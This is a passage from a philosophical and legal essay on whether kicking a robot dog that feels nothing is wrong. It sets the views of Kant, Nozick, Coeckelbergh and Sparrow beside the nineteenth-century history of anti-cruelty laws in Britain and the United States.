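5. *Moral conclusion:* So people ought not to make a habit of cruelty to animals.

Flattery's 2023 paper *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* combines the first three steps into one premise, that regularly treating animals badly makes people more likely to treat humans badly. He calls this factual premise crucial and takes the moral one for granted. That seems right, because few people would deny that one should avoid becoming a danger to others, while the evidence that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to humans is disputed.

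These steps do not depend on Kant's view that animals have no moral status. Someone who thinks that kicking a dog wrongs the dog can accept every step and treat the conclusion as a further reason not to kick it. The steps also concern habits, so a man who kicks his robot dog once, on a bad day, is unlikely to lose his sympathy for people.

In Kant's later version of the argument, people owe it to themselves to preserve the feelings that help them act well. The man on his own therefore does wrong as soon as he weakens those feelings, even if he never harms anybody. The argument no longer depends on the third step as a prediction about his conduct, but it still depends on the second.

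### Nozick's baseball

The political philosopher Robert Nozick raised the standard objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks why, if it is perfectly all right in itself to do anything at all to an animal, doing it would make anyone treat people worse. A person who keeps in mind a clear line between animals and human beings should be able to treat the two differently, just as Nozick can enjoy hitting a baseball squarely with a bat without becoming more likely to do the same to somebody's head. He also asks, "Do butchers commit more murders?" and adds that the fair comparison is with other people who have knives around. He accepts that whether cruelty spreads is a matter for evidence, but he sees no obvious reason to expect it to if cruelty to animals is not wrong in itself.

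He also notes that the indirect reason would disappear for the last person on earth, who has nobody left to mistreat. Kant's later text has an answer to this, which is that the last person still has duties to himself. Many readers will still feel that this answer is wrong, because the problem with the last person torturing a dog seems to be what happens to the dog.

One reply to Nozick is that an animal, unlike a baseball, cries out. Its reactions call up the same feeling that a person's do, and that feeling may arise before the person hearing them thinks about the difference between species. A slaughterman can be clear about how he ranks pigs and people and still get used to the sound of screaming. Nozick addressed his puzzle to sophisticated readers who can draw distinctions and act on them, which leaves out the children Locke had in mind, and perhaps most adults when they are angry.

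Another reply is that animals do matter. This removes the puzzle, because a person who torments them is getting used to wronging a victim. Nozick wants his readers to reach roughly this conclusion, as he thinks that animals count for something. But the reply gives up Kant's claim that the wrong is only indirect, and people who oppose cruelty to robots because it damages character, while conceding that robots feel nothing, can't use it. The only reply left for the robot dog is that people's feelings respond to its yelps whatever they believe about the dog.

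### From dogs to robot dogs

In 2015 the robot maker Boston Dynamics released a video of a man giving Spot, a four-legged robot, hard kicks to show that it could recover its balance. Many viewers were horrified, and according to MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*, the animal rights organisation PETA commented on the incident. Darling worried about the effect on the people doing the kicking. At the Aspen Ideas Festival she said, "We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots."

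Like Darling, the philosopher Susan Anderson, who works on machine ethics, extends Kant's reasoning to robots. She argued in 2011 that people should treat even beings without moral standing respectfully if there is any chance that doing otherwise would affect how people treat one another. She added that Kant's argument grows stronger the more closely a machine resembles a human. The "any chance" standard is far too strict, because it would forbid chess if somebody could show that a few players become spiteful when they lose.

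Applying the argument to robots changes its first step. Animals in pain react as people do because both are in pain. For robots, the defender has to say that an imitation of the reaction draws on the same sympathy, even in a listener who knows it is an imitation. Flattery therefore limits the argument to what he calls sentient-like robots, which look and behave like beings that feel. This excludes car-factory robots and Roombas, although people grow fond of their Roombas.

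Kant's argument is in one respect stronger for robots than for dogs. Some readers find his indirect view of dogs repugnant because it ignores the harm to the dog. A robot that feels nothing has no such harm to ignore, so an indirect reason for restraint may be the only kind there is.

### Coeckelbergh and the Kantian dog

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, uses Kant's example as a tool for thinking about cases in which nobody can show that a being matters for its own sake. A "Kantian dog" is anything that people believe to have no direct moral standing, or whose direct standing is unknown. He proposes that a robot of this kind should have *indirect* moral standing if at least one of four conditions holds:

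1. Other people would see someone who treats the robot badly as a bad person, or as likely to treat people badly.
2. A person has become attached to the robot and has feelings for it.
3. People play or work with the robot, and it is desirable that they continue.
4. The person dealing with the robot seriously doubts whether it has moral standing of its own.

Each condition is sufficient, and Coeckelbergh allows that there may be others. In every case the reason concerns a human being. One should not smash a care robot that comforts a patient, because the patient cares about it. A child enjoys playing with a dog and a blind person needs a guide dog, so harming either dog would harm that person, whatever one thinks about dogs. The same is true of a robot in either role.

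Attachment and collaboration give the man with the robot dog no reason to stop, since he is alone, has no affection for the machine and does nothing with it except kick it. He is also certain that it feels nothing, so he has no doubt to respect. If he sometimes wondered what the yelping meant, Coeckelbergh would tell him to err on the side of caution. People have often been wrong about who matters, including other human beings, and Kant himself was confident about dogs. (It is odd to call this an indirect reason, though. The doubter is worried that the robot itself may have a claim on him, so his caution is for the robot's sake.)

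That leaves the first condition, Coeckelbergh's version of the character argument. It concerns how the person would look to himself and to others, so it need not depend on proof that cruelty spreads. It applies even if the man acts in private, because the question is what people *would* think of him if they knew. But the answer then depends on who is judging. Some viewers of the Boston Dynamics video were appalled and others saw an engineering test. In a town where everybody regards kicking a robot dog as no worse than kicking a football, the first condition fails and the man has no reason to stop.

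Coeckelbergh anticipates the charge of relativism and replies that moral experience teaches people that some ways of living are bad for them, so not everything is acceptable. He adds that the supposedly absolute standards of earlier philosophers also changed with time and place. This is a reasonable warning against overconfidence, but it does not settle who is right when the neighbours disagree about the robot, which is when they would want guidance.

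### Flattery's defence and his verdict

Flattery does rely on the factual premise, and he defends the argument against the main objections to it. Johnson and Verdicchio object that robots, unlike animals, do not suffer. Flattery replies that this misunderstands Kant's argument, since Kant never treated the dog's suffering as the reason for sparing it. Kant was concerned with people's habits of responding to signs of suffering, and a robot can display those signs.

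The philosopher Paula Sweeney has a better objection, which is close to Nozick's. She argues that people believe a kicked dog feels pain and a kicked robot does not, so someone who habitually kicks robots is not getting into the habit of hurting things he believes can feel. Flattery replies that moral reactions are not very sensitive to such beliefs. He cites cases in which people responded to something they knew was a machine: Bartneck's experiments, Darling's workshop and mallet study, the reaction to Spot, and the grief on social media when vandals dismembered hitchBOT, a simple hitchhiking robot, in 2015.

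This evidence supports the part of the premise that matters most against Nozick, that sympathy can respond to a yelp regardless of belief. It doesn't show that overriding the response wears it away, or makes a person harsher with people. Someone might hesitate for a few seconds before striking a toy insect whether or not striking it would have these effects. A surgeon may learn to override the ordinary reaction to cutting into a living body in the operating theatre without losing it elsewhere. The owner of the robot dog may likewise learn only that this robot's yelping means nothing.

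Flattery also considers a principle drawn from Sparrow's work on sexual violence against robots, that abusing a robot can encourage the corresponding abuse of people only if it *represents* that abuse. On this principle, the robot dog's owner would be in no danger so long as he is not picturing a real dog. Flattery replies that people either do not represent a living being when they deal with such a robot, in which case their moral reactions show that the principle is false, or do so unconsciously, in which case the principle gives them no protection. But in the first case the moral reactions do not show this, because the principle concerns what makes abuse spread, and a moral reaction to a robot is not yet a case of abuse spreading. To refute the principle, he would need evidence of people who abused robots without picturing anyone and then behaved worse to someone real.

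Flattery acknowledges that he knows of no study linking abuse of robots to abuse of people. Danaher would draw on the debate over violent video games as readily as on animals, but Flattery thinks research on cruelty to animals is the closer parallel because animals and robots are both physically present. He admits that this research has not established the direction of the influence.

Another objection is that rights granted for the sake of humans are not really rights. David Gunkel, John-Stewart Gordon and, in earlier work, Coeckelbergh object to protecting a being while giving it no claim of its own. Flattery replies that this objection assumes the robot is the kind of being that could have claims, which his argument denies. His opponents can dispute his premise, but they cannot fault him for reasoning from it.

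He then asks whether a sound argument about behaviour would justify a law. Such a law would have to be modelled on anti-cruelty law, since property law leaves the man free to kick his own robot. But if lawmakers should ban whatever makes people more likely to mistreat each other, they would also have to ban a third glass of wine and perhaps some stressful jobs, including police work. Flattery answers only that robots differ in how much concern they deserve and that deciding how much morality the law should enforce is always difficult. The objection is more damaging than he allows, because the law lets the robot's owner drink alone every evening, though there is much better evidence that drink makes some men violent than that kicking robots does.

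If sentience confers moral status and robots lack sentience, he himself thinks the argument survives the objections, and that the man ought to stop kicking if such habits plausibly harden people. But the argument's purpose is to protect humans, and the risk to them arises only because companies make machines that seem to feel. Its defenders therefore have a prior reason to minimize the appearance of sentience in robots, although other considerations, such as the benefits of a lifelike robot in health care, can outweigh it. Kant could not have proposed this for dogs, because people did not design them.

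### The master and the machine

Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019), in *Sympathy for Dolores*, differ from Flattery in their concern that a robot pet that never objects may harm its owner even if he never kicks it. They start from virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions by the character they express and form. On this view, abusing a robot is wrong because it shows a defect in the abuser's character, strengthens that defect and sets others a bad example. They reject rights for robots, which they regard as tools, but think that social robots deserve some moral consideration.

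To explain why the same is not true of cars or toasters, Cappuccio and colleagues use recognition theory, which holds that people form their sense of who they are partly through how others acknowledge them. A social robot imitates this acknowledgement by responding to its owner as someone who matters and is in charge. Unlike a human subordinate, it cannot resent its owner, judge him or leave unless its designers provide for it. Cappuccio and colleagues fear that an owner with such unlimited authority will come to feel entitled to it and become less considerate towards other people.

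If the kicker's robot dog cowers after each kick and then trots back wagging its tail, he experiences hurting something and remaining its master. Cappuccio and colleagues would say that he is cultivating a vice, but they would not necessarily stop him. They want their theory to guide designers, employers and film-makers and to offer good examples, but they decline to censor what adults do with their robots in private, even when it may corrupt them. They also think that judgement depends on circumstances, such as whether a man uses a robot violently for pleasure or in a supervised programme to overcome violent tendencies.

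They consider the objection that a sensible owner can tell a robot from a living thing and will keep his responses to the two separate. They reply that moral habits form largely without deliberate thought, so knowing that a relationship is simulated does not prevent it from shaping a person. They also warn against training oneself to feel nothing for robots, since habitually suppressing feeling may reduce a person's empathy.

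One of their own examples is a problem for this reply. They imagine a worker who tests walking robots by kicking them hard and gets used to seeing them as mere machines. They excuse him because he has never formed a social relationship with the robots and his task requires him not to. But if habits form regardless of what a person believes, it is unclear why his job should protect him. Locke, who thought that the butcher's trade hardened the butcher, would have expected the worker's job to harden him too. If kicking robots at work doesn't make the worker cruel elsewhere, perhaps the same is true of the man at home.

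Cappuccio and colleagues say that their argument does not depend on benefits to anyone, and they consider this an advantage over theories that require evidence of harm. Their argument still depends on the factual claim that habits formed with robots become part of a person's character, and they acknowledge that there are no systematic long-term studies of this.

### Cruelty that shows a vice

Sparrow, who objected to robot dogs as companions for lonely old people, has tried to make the argument without the factual claim that cruelty to robots changes how people behave. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, calls the usual version the "cruel habits" argument and thinks it has limited use. Researchers have argued for decades, without agreeing, about whether violent media and pornography change behaviour, and someone who doubts that they do will not be persuaded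 by a parallel claim about robots.

He argues instead that cruelty to a robot can *reveal* a vice, whether or not it causes anything. Virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic feelings and fantasies, and only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot. He gives three examples to show that people already judge in this way. In the first, a man buys a lifelike robot dog so that he can fly into a rage at it and beat it to pieces with a baseball bat. In the second, a man who owns two robot butlers speaks politely to the white one, and swears at the black one and beats it. In the third, someone builds a robot that looks like a former partner and sexually assaults it.

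On this account, a man who kicks his robot dog every evening is open to criticism now, even if he is gentle with every living creature for the rest of his life. This avoids the dispute over evidence, but the argument has two limits. First, it depends on his motive, because someone who kicks the robot to see how its balance works, or the way people kick a door that sticks, takes no pleasure in the thought of suffering. Second, if the kicking only reveals his cruelty, a law that made him stop would leave him just as cruel. So Sparrow's argument gives a reason to think badly of the man but very little reason for a rule to protect the robot.

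The argument also applies to much more than robots. Sparrow accepts that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical, and says that someone who enjoys poring over accounts of rape and murder may be vicious. The same would seem to be true of a player who relishes shooting people in a video game. People who think fiction is a harmless outlet for ugly feelings will reject Sparrow's premise, and he gives them little reason to change their minds.

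### Kindness that fails to show a virtue

Sparrow thinks kicking a robot dog shows cruelty even though patting one does not show kindness. He finds nothing to admire in an imagined owner who pats his robot dog every day, cuddles it, takes it for "walks" and gives it "treats". He thinks this asymmetry needs an explanation, and offers two.

The weaker explanation is that people are generally quicker to condemn than to praise. A failed attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, because the motive is the same, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help is much less admirable than real help and makes people wonder how much the helper cared. Cruelty to a robot is still cruelty even though it is bound to fail, as there is nothing to hurt, while kindness to a robot is less admirable because it is bound to fail too.

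The main explanation concerns practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is worth pursuing and how to achieve it in the world as it is. According to Sparrow, every virtue requires practical wisdom, but vices do not. A practically wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from being patted. This extends his earlier objection to robot pets, that the owner's affection rests on a failure to see the world accurately. He makes an exception for someone who reasonably mistakes the robot for a real dog. He also thinks that a person who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing real concern for dogs, since the immediate reaction is to what the robot represents.

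This last concession makes the asymmetry somewhat harder to defend. If a wince at a robot can be about dogs, so can a pat, for instance when a woman strokes an AIBO because it reminds her of the spaniel she had to give up. Sparrow finds it hard to see how patting a robot could express affection for real dogs, because the person has chosen the representation instead of the animal. But the man who kicks his robot every night also chooses a representation, knowing that nothing suffers. Sparrow has to hold that pleasure in a picture of suffering is enough for vice while tenderness towards a picture of a dog is not enough for virtue, and has to justify the difference by appealing to the requirement of practical wisdom.

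Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, argues against that requirement. He argues that vice needs knowledge as well, because a person must understand what he is doing to do wrong deliberately, and an unwitting bad habit would hardly count as vice. He also points out that virtue takes time to develop, so a person could sensibly practise kindness on a robot now in order to be kind to people later, even knowing that the robot does not benefit. Coeckelbergh adds that if people do praise virtue less readily than they condemn vice, perhaps they should praise it more.

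The point about practice is the stronger of the two, and Sparrow partly grants it. He says that if behaviour towards robots shapes behaviour towards people and animals, there may be a case for robots that encourage "kindness". How much his asymmetry matters in practice therefore depends on whether robots have this effect, a question he hoped to leave aside. A parent choosing a robot dog for a child wants to know what the child will learn from it, and is unlikely to mind that patting the robot is not yet a virtue.

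Sparrow had tested his intuitions only on audiences at conferences and seminars, and regretted not running an experiment. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) reports what it describes as the first such experiment. It tested whether observers condemn vice towards robots more strongly than they praise virtue towards them, when they judge the person's character and whether the act was permissible. The results did not confirm the asymmetry. This weakens Sparrow's impression that his intuitions are widely shared, but he also made a claim about how people *ought* to judge the man who kicks and the owner who cuddles, and a survey of how they do judge cannot settle that.

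## How cruelty to animals became a crime

Darling's 2012 proposal is modeled on the laws against animal abuse, so it matters why legislators passed them. If they wanted to stop people from growing cruel, the reason Locke and Kant would have given, a similar law could cover a robot that feels nothing. If they wanted to spare animals pain, a law for robots would need a different justification. The evidence comes from the wording of the statutes, the people who campaigned for them and the judges who applied them, mostly in Britain and the United States in the nineteenth century.

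### Damage to an owner or a nuisance to the public

Before these statutes, English and American courts had no general offence of cruelty to animals. In 1641, the Puritans of Massachusetts did forbid "Tirranny or Crueltie" towards animals kept for human use. However, Kelch (2013) argues in *A Short History of (Mostly) Western Animal Law* that they were mainly protecting property and promoting their religion, and there is no evidence that anyone enforced the rule.

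Elsewhere a prosecutor had to show that the act harmed people. One possible charge was malicious mischief, the crime of destroying someone else's property out of spite. Judges considered more than the owner's loss. In *People v. Smith* (1825), a New York court held that wantonly killing a useful animal showed a depravity that was dangerous to society and likely to provoke a fight. But a man who wantonly killed his own horse was not guilty of malicious mischief.

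The other possible charge was public nuisance. In 1834 a court in Washington, D.C., heard the case of Daniel Jackson, who had killed a cow with clubs and stones in the street. The indictment stressed the terror and disturbance he had caused nearby citizens. The same charge would not have applied if he had killed the cow out of sight.

*Enforcing Sympathy* (2019), a study of 55 court decisions on animal cruelty, mostly from after the American Civil War, shows that judges reasoned about enslaved people in the same way as about animals. In *Commonwealth v. Turner* (1827), the General Court of Virginia held that it had no jurisdiction over a master who had savagely beaten his slave. The court said he could have been punished for disturbing the public if he had done it in the marketplace, as he could for beating a horse there, and that nobody would pretend the law was acting for the horse's sake.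 The enslaved man had only the indirect protection that Kant thought appropriate for a dog. Such a law fully accounts for the wrong only if the victim has no claim of his own, and the Virginia court was terribly mistaken about that.

### Statutes against cruelty, 1821 to 1867

The first modern anti-cruelty laws made it an offence for a man to mistreat his own animal, but at first they changed little else.

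| Law | Animals covered | Acts forbidden | Whose animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, 1821 | Horses and cattle | Cruelly beating | Anyone's |
| Martin's Act, United Kingdom, 1822 | Horses, mules, asses, sheep and cattle | Wantonly and cruelly beating or ill-treating | Anyone's |
| New York, 1829, first part | Horses, oxen, other cattle and sheep | Maliciously killing, maiming or wounding | Another person's |
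| New York, 1829, second part | The same | Maliciously and cruelly beating or torturing | The offender's own or another person's |
| New York, 1866 | Horses, mules, oxen, cattle, sheep "or other animal" | Maliciously killing, maiming, wounding, injuring or torturing, or cruelly beating, by act or neglect | The offender's own or another person's |
| New York, 1867 | "Any living creature" | Overdriving, overloading, torturing, tormenting, starving, unnecessarily or cruelly beating, needlessly mutilating or killing | Anyone's or nobody's |

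Maine's legislators left no record of their reasons. They cannot have been protecting owners, since the law applied to owners too. But they did not treat the offence as serious, setting a penalty of two to five dollars or up to thirty days in jail. An early Vermont statute allowed up to five years in prison for maliciously killing or maiming another person's livestock.

Martin's Act is named after Richard Martin, who had to accept a narrow list of protected animals to get it through Parliament. In 1835, Parliament extended the protection to other domestic animals and banned animal baiting and fighting. According to Kelch, the ban left out rat fighting, which became more popular as a result.

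New York's early cruelty law, which some historians date to 1828, had two parts with different purposes. The first prohibited killing, maiming or wounding an animal, which destroys its market value, but only if the animal belonged to someone else. The second prohibited beating and torture, which hurt an animal whoever owns it, and so it applied to owners too. A man who beat his own horse to death therefore broke the law by beating it but not by killing it. He could also legally let it starve, since neither part required him to feed it.

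It is harder to tell whether the second part was meant to benefit the horse or the public. The word "maliciously" suggests an interest in the offender's character. The list of animals fits neither purpose, because it leaves out dogs. A dog feels pain as a cow does, and a boy can learn cruelty just as easily by hurting either one. The legislators probably reused the list from property law. Courts could think the same way. In 1856 a Minnesota court held that a man who had shot a dog had not broken a law protecting horses, cattle and "other beasts", because "beasts" did not cover animals that had no value in law.

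Judges also weakened the rule about owners. *Enforcing Sympathy* finds that they generally read provisions like New York's second part as restating the old law of public nuisance, which did not apply on private premises. In *State v. Smith* (1858) the Supreme Court of Texas threw out an indictment against a man who had beaten his own animal to death, although the Texas statute did not exempt owners. The court feared that malicious neighbours would use concern for animals as an excuse to spy on each other, and thought this would be worse than any known amount of cruelty to animals.

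### Henry Bergh's laws

The 1866 and 1867 laws were largely the work of Henry Bergh, a well-connected New Yorker who had seen cruelty to animals and the efforts of the British animal protection society while travelling in Europe. In 1866 he obtained a charter for the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) and an amended statute that covered neglect. But the statute kept the word "maliciously", so a carter who whipped an exhausted horse could answer that he bore it no ill will and only wanted to deliver his load.

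The 1867 act dropped that word. It also banned animal fights, cruel transport, and abandoning sick animals to die in public, and it required anyone who impounded an animal to feed it. ASPCA agents could arrest offenders without a warrant. Scientists at medical colleges and the state university obtained an exemption for properly conducted experiments, and similar exemptions survive in some modern laws.

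In *People v. Tinsdale* (1868), the driver and the conductor of an overcrowded horse-drawn railcar argued that they worked for the company and had not chosen the horses. The court replied that it could assume intent from the act, and each man had to pay 250 dollars. According to *Enforcing Sympathy*, New York courts convicted 1,533 people in the society's first six years, and 819 of them had driven lame, sick or disabled horses. Only 31 convictions were for dog or cock fights.

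These numbers fit poorly with the view that the law was aimed at people who enjoy cruelty, because most offenders seem to have been working men with a load to deliver. A horse suffered as much under a carter thinking about his wages as under a sadist, and after 1867 the law treated the two men alike.

### Evidence that the concern was human character

William Hogarth, whose engravings Kant used as an illustration, published the *Four Stages of Cruelty* in 1751, seventy years before Maine's law. In the first print, the boy Tom Nero tortures a dog. In the second, he is a grown man beating a worn-out horse, which Banerjee's *The Four Stages of Cruelty* describes as the next step after boyhood abuses such as hanging a kitten. He commits murder in the third, and his body is dissected in the fourth. The Be Kind exhibit's *The Importance of the Visual* places the series among the earliest uses of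 art for humane education, the teaching of kindness to animals.

Hogarth makes the character argument through the order of the prints, but his stated aim was to protect animals. Princeton University's *The Four Stages of Cruelty* (2008) quotes his hope of preventing the "cruel treatment of poor Animals" that made London's streets so disagreeable "to the human mind". He mentions the animals and the passers-by, but not murder. His main aim may therefore have been to stop cruelty to animals, with the murder included to frighten people into sparing them.

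The arrangement of the early criminal codes is stronger evidence. New Hampshire, Michigan, Minnesota and Pennsylvania were among the states that put cruelty to animals in a chapter on offences against chastity, decency and morality. New Hampshire's chapter also covered adultery, blasphemy, profane swearing and digging up dead bodies. In Minnesota the next section forbade people to work or attend a dance on a Sunday. No code had a chapter on offences against animals, so cruelty had to go under some other heading. But Michigan's legislators evidently chose morality deliberately, because they put the malicious killing of another person's livestock under offences against property.

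Some judges still saw cruelty to animals as an offense against public morals after Bergh's reforms. In 1873 several companies that ran horse-drawn stages asked a New York court to stop the ASPCA from arresting their drivers. One of the judges, Shea, wrote that laws against cruelty to animals were meant to protect humane feeling from "pernicious effects of bad example". He compared cruelty with drunkenness, which the law could punish in public but not in private. In 1887 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a man who had released a captive fox for dogs to tear apart, and said his offense was against public morals rather than any right of the fox.

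Deckha (2013) argues in *Welfarist and Imperial* that anti-cruelty laws helped the Victorian upper and middle classes to present themselves as more civilised than the poor at home and the peoples they ruled abroad. Reformers attacked the blood sports of the lower classes but left fox hunting alone. The New York records list no convictions before 1872 for any pastime of the rich, which fits this pattern. Deckha grants that some legislators and judges were concerned about animals, but says this concern was not their only motive.

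Her argument is about prejudice and Kant's is about what cruelty does to the person who commits it, but the two can be hard to separate in practice, because a legislator who bans dog fights to improve the spectators' morals has already judged that those people's morals need improving. A law that protected robots for the sake of public morals would raise the same difficulty as Coeckelbergh's first condition, since neighbours may disagree about whether kicking a machine is shameful.

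### Evidence that the concern was the animals

Other writers objected to cruelty because of what it did to the animal. In 1776 the English clergyman Humphrey Primatt asked his readers to treat animals as they would want to be treated in the animals' place. A few years later the philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham complained that jurists had neglected animals' interests and so reduced animals to things. He thought it irrelevant whether an animal could reason or talk, and asked, "Can they suffer?" In the same passage he compared the legal position of animals with that of slaves, and hoped that animals would one day acquire the rights that tyranny had kept from them.

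Lord Erskine brought a bill to protect animals before the House of Lords in 1809. He told the Lords that animals were created "for our use, but not for our abuse", and that their rights, though subordinate to human ones, ought to be as sacred. The Lords passed the bill, but the Commons rejected it. Erskine accepted that people may work animals and eat them, but he thought people still owed them something, and Bergh's generation held both views too.

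American campaigners used similar language. Bergh began by collecting the signatures of a hundred prominent New Yorkers for a Declaration of the Rights of Animals. The historian Susan Pearson studied his movement in her 2011 book *The Rights of the Defenseless*, which *Neither Sad nor Strange* (Pallesen, 2013) reviews. Pearson argues that the reformers had to explain how a dependent creature could have rights, since Americans tied rights to independence and reason. They answered that animals and children had rights because they could feel pain. In Pallesen's summary, the reformers came to see rights as protection rather than liberty.

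The reformers also used the character argument. According to Pearson, they linked violence against animals and children to domestic violence and murder, and thought it all came from the same part of the human heart. This argument was compatible with their other one, and campaigners had good reason to use both when addressing a legislature. Using one in their pamphlets therefore does not show that they were insincere about the other.

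Affection for animals seems to have had little to do with Bergh's own efforts. A contemporary who asked his colleagues what drove him reported that Bergh did not love horses and disliked dogs. He was an exception to Darling's suggestion that people want to protect the things they relate to. She may still be right about the public, which supplied the society with members and money. Pearson attributes the joint protection of animals and children to the place both had come to hold in the family's affections.

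In one of his first cases, Bergh had the captain and crew of a ship arrested for carrying live turtles from Florida on their backs, with their flippers pierced and tied together. The court acquitted the men because it did not believe that turtles could feel pain or suffer from lack of food and water. This reasoning suggests that the court did not think the law was only about the sailors' characters. About forty years later, another court upheld a conviction for cruelty in shipping sea turtles.

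### Which purpose the judges adopted

Historians disagree about how far judges followed the animal protectionists. Pearson (2005), in *The Cow and the Plow*, argues that protectionists tried to define the harm of cruelty as the animal's suffering, but that judges focused on human morality and the danger to society. *Enforcing Sympathy* finds that judges in New York, Arkansas and a few other states went further and treated inflicting pain as a new kind of offence.

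The best examples of courts treating cruelty as a wrong to the animal itself are *People v. Brunell* (1874) and *Grise v. State* (1881). In *Brunell*, a New York judge told a jury that "pain is an evil" and asked it to imagine thousands of omnibus horses pleading for a careful verdict. The jury convicted two men who had let an injured horse pull a bus. In *Grise*, the Supreme Court of Arkansas wrote that the state's new law seemed to protect "some abstract rights" of animals, and that it applied even in closed rooms and secluded forests, where no onlooker could be shocked.

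Such remarks are not conclusive. The Arkansas court was hearing the case of a man who had killed a pig that kept eating his crops, and it found that he had not killed the animal needlessly. Its remarks about rights did not affect the result, so later courts were free to ignore them. The court also thought the law might elevate humanity by enlarging its sympathies.

The change in the rules about malice is better evidence because those rules decided cases. In Missouri in 1886, a man named Hackfath was hauling lumber when a horse refused to pull. He hit it on the head with a club, and it died. He argued that the jury should acquit him unless it found that he had meant to torture and kill the horse. The appeal court disagreed because he had meant to strike the blow and was responsible for the result. A court concerned mainly with wicked character would have given his motive more weight. Pearson's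 account seems right about the reasons many judges gave, but *Enforcing Sympathy* is more convincing about how the rules were changing.

Human interests still came first under the new offence. Courts excused pain inflicted for food, training, surgery or the defence of property, and they disagreed about sport. A Missouri court allowed pigeon shooting in 1877, but Colorado's Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that amusement did not justify it. The legal scholar Gary Francione, whose work Deckha builds on, argues that judges who asked whether suffering was "necessary" nearly always put human interests above those of animals. This is a serious criticism of how well the laws protected animals, but it does not show that the laws had a different purpose, since a law can be meant to benefit animals and still give them very little.

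### *Stephens v. State*

The Mississippi Supreme Court's opinion in *Stephens v. State* contains both purposes. The court decided the case in January 1888, though lawyers usually date it to 1887. Dave Stephens had found a neighbour's hogs in his crop. The neighbour helped him get them out but refused to help when they broke in again. Stephens chased them for some time, failed to drive them out, fetched his gun and killed several.

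Prosecutors charged Stephens under a Mississippi law that made it a crime to cruelly beat, abuse, starve, torture or purposely injure an animal, whether one's own or someone else's. At the trial he asked the judge to tell the jury to acquit him if he had shot the hogs to protect his crop and not out of cruelty. The judge refused, and Stephens lost.

The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Judge Arnold, writing for the court, held that the statute was "for the benefit of animals, as creatures capable of feeling and suffering", and had nothing to do with their status as property or their owners' losses. Stephens might still owe his neighbour for the hogs, but that was a matter for a civil suit.

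Judge Arnold then held that Stephens had committed no crime unless he had acted from a "spirit of cruelty" or a disposition to inflict unnecessary pain. Guilt in criminal law often depends on a defendant's state of mind, even when the law does not aim to improve the defendant. Murder requires intent, for example, but the law against it exists to protect victims. So the motive test need not be a return to concern with the offender's character, even though a bullet hurts a hog just as much whatever the farmer is feeling.

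The rest of the opinion begins with the words "speaking for myself", so it carries no legal authority. In it, Judge Arnold gave several reasons for being kind to animals, without separating them. He wrote that people who deliberately hurt the weak are mean and cowardly, and that animals cannot protect themselves. Animals also spend their lives serving people, he wrote, and perhaps feel pain as keenly as people do. He said cruelty to them shows a vicious nature and leads "inevitably" to cruelty to people. The claim about a vicious nature resembles Sparrow's argument that cruelty reveals a vice, and the claim that it leads to cruelty to people is the character argument.

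Judge Arnold also mentioned several biblical rules, including the one against taking a bird that is sitting on its young. Aquinas had suggested that such rules keep people from being cruel to each other, but Arnold took them as proof that God cares about animals.

Judge Arnold ended his discussion by writing that people should treat animals kindly and justly, even if their only reason is that it teaches them to treat one another the same way. He was offering a minimum reason to readers unmoved by the animals' own claims, though the sentence sounds like Kant when read alone. The Mississippi Supreme Court had already held that the statute was for the animals' benefit, and the argument about human character was Arnold's additional reason for approving of it.

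### Statutes that name sentience

Some laws now recognise that animals can feel. Since 2009, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has required the Union and its member states to give full regard to animals' welfare in several policy areas "since animals are sentient beings", while also respecting religious rites and cultural traditions. In 2013 Oregon's legislature declared that animals are sentient beings capable of experiencing pain, stress and fear. New Zealand amended its animal welfare law in 2015 to recognise that animals are sentient.

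In the United Kingdom, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 created a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals as sentient beings. The act does not create a cruelty offence. It covers vertebrates as well as octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters, which the government added after commissioning a review of the scientific evidence that they can suffer.

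The crabs and lobsters are a problem for Darling's claim that protection follows fondness more than biology. Few people keep lobsters as pets, and many more eat them. She is right that sentiment affects which animals receive the most protection, and a rule about government policy does much less for a lobster than the criminal law does for a dog. But Parliament extended the rule to these animals because they probably feel something, whether or not people find them appealing.

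In England and Wales, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects vertebrates, and ministers may extend it to other animals only if scientific evidence satisfies them that those animals can experience pain or suffering. A robot could not pass this test, even if it met the legal definition of an animal and convincingly imitated pain.

A law that expressly mentions sentience does not necessarily treat animals generously. Kelch argued in 2013 that modern welfare rules draw on a very narrow part of the science of animal minds and assume that farming and experimenting on animals are acceptable. Legislators have more clearly settled on sentience as the reason for protecting animals, and that reason cannot apply to a robot.

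### What a law for robots could borrow

Darling agrees that robots do not suffer, so a law protecting them could not adopt the purpose that the Mississippi court found in its statute. It could borrow only the older concern with the people who commit or witness cruelty. That concern has a respectable legal history, and the best precedent for robots may be a law in New Hampshire's chapter on morality that forbade people to dig up the dead or damage tombs. Corpses and tombs cannot feel anything, but legislators thought it right to protect them because of what they mean to the living.

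A legislature that relied on this precedent would need to say who is affected when somebody mistreats a robot. The easiest case is mistreatment that other people witness. If a man smashed a lifelike robot dog in a playground, a law could treat him much as the court in Washington treated Daniel Jackson, who had terrified the people in the street. The law could protect bystanders without assuming anything about the man's character, and existing rules against disorderly conduct might be enough.

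A man who kicks his own robot dog at home is a harder case. Anti-cruelty law now covers a man who kicks a living dog at home, largely because legislators and judges came to see the dog as the victim. The Arkansas court could disregard whether the cruelty was private because the animal was present either way. Judge Shea thought the law was about public example and believed it did not cover private vice. A robot law with his purpose would therefore tend to exclude private conduct too, and would lack the power to restrain owners, which Darling wanted to copy.

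Legislators could reply that the old chapters on morality punished private conduct such as adultery, but most of those offences have fallen out of use, partly because people stopped thinking the state should punish a vice that harms nobody else. To restrain a robot's owner, a legislature would have to show that what he does at home makes him more dangerous to other people. Judge Arnold thought cruelty to animals had this effect "inevitably", but he cited no evidence.

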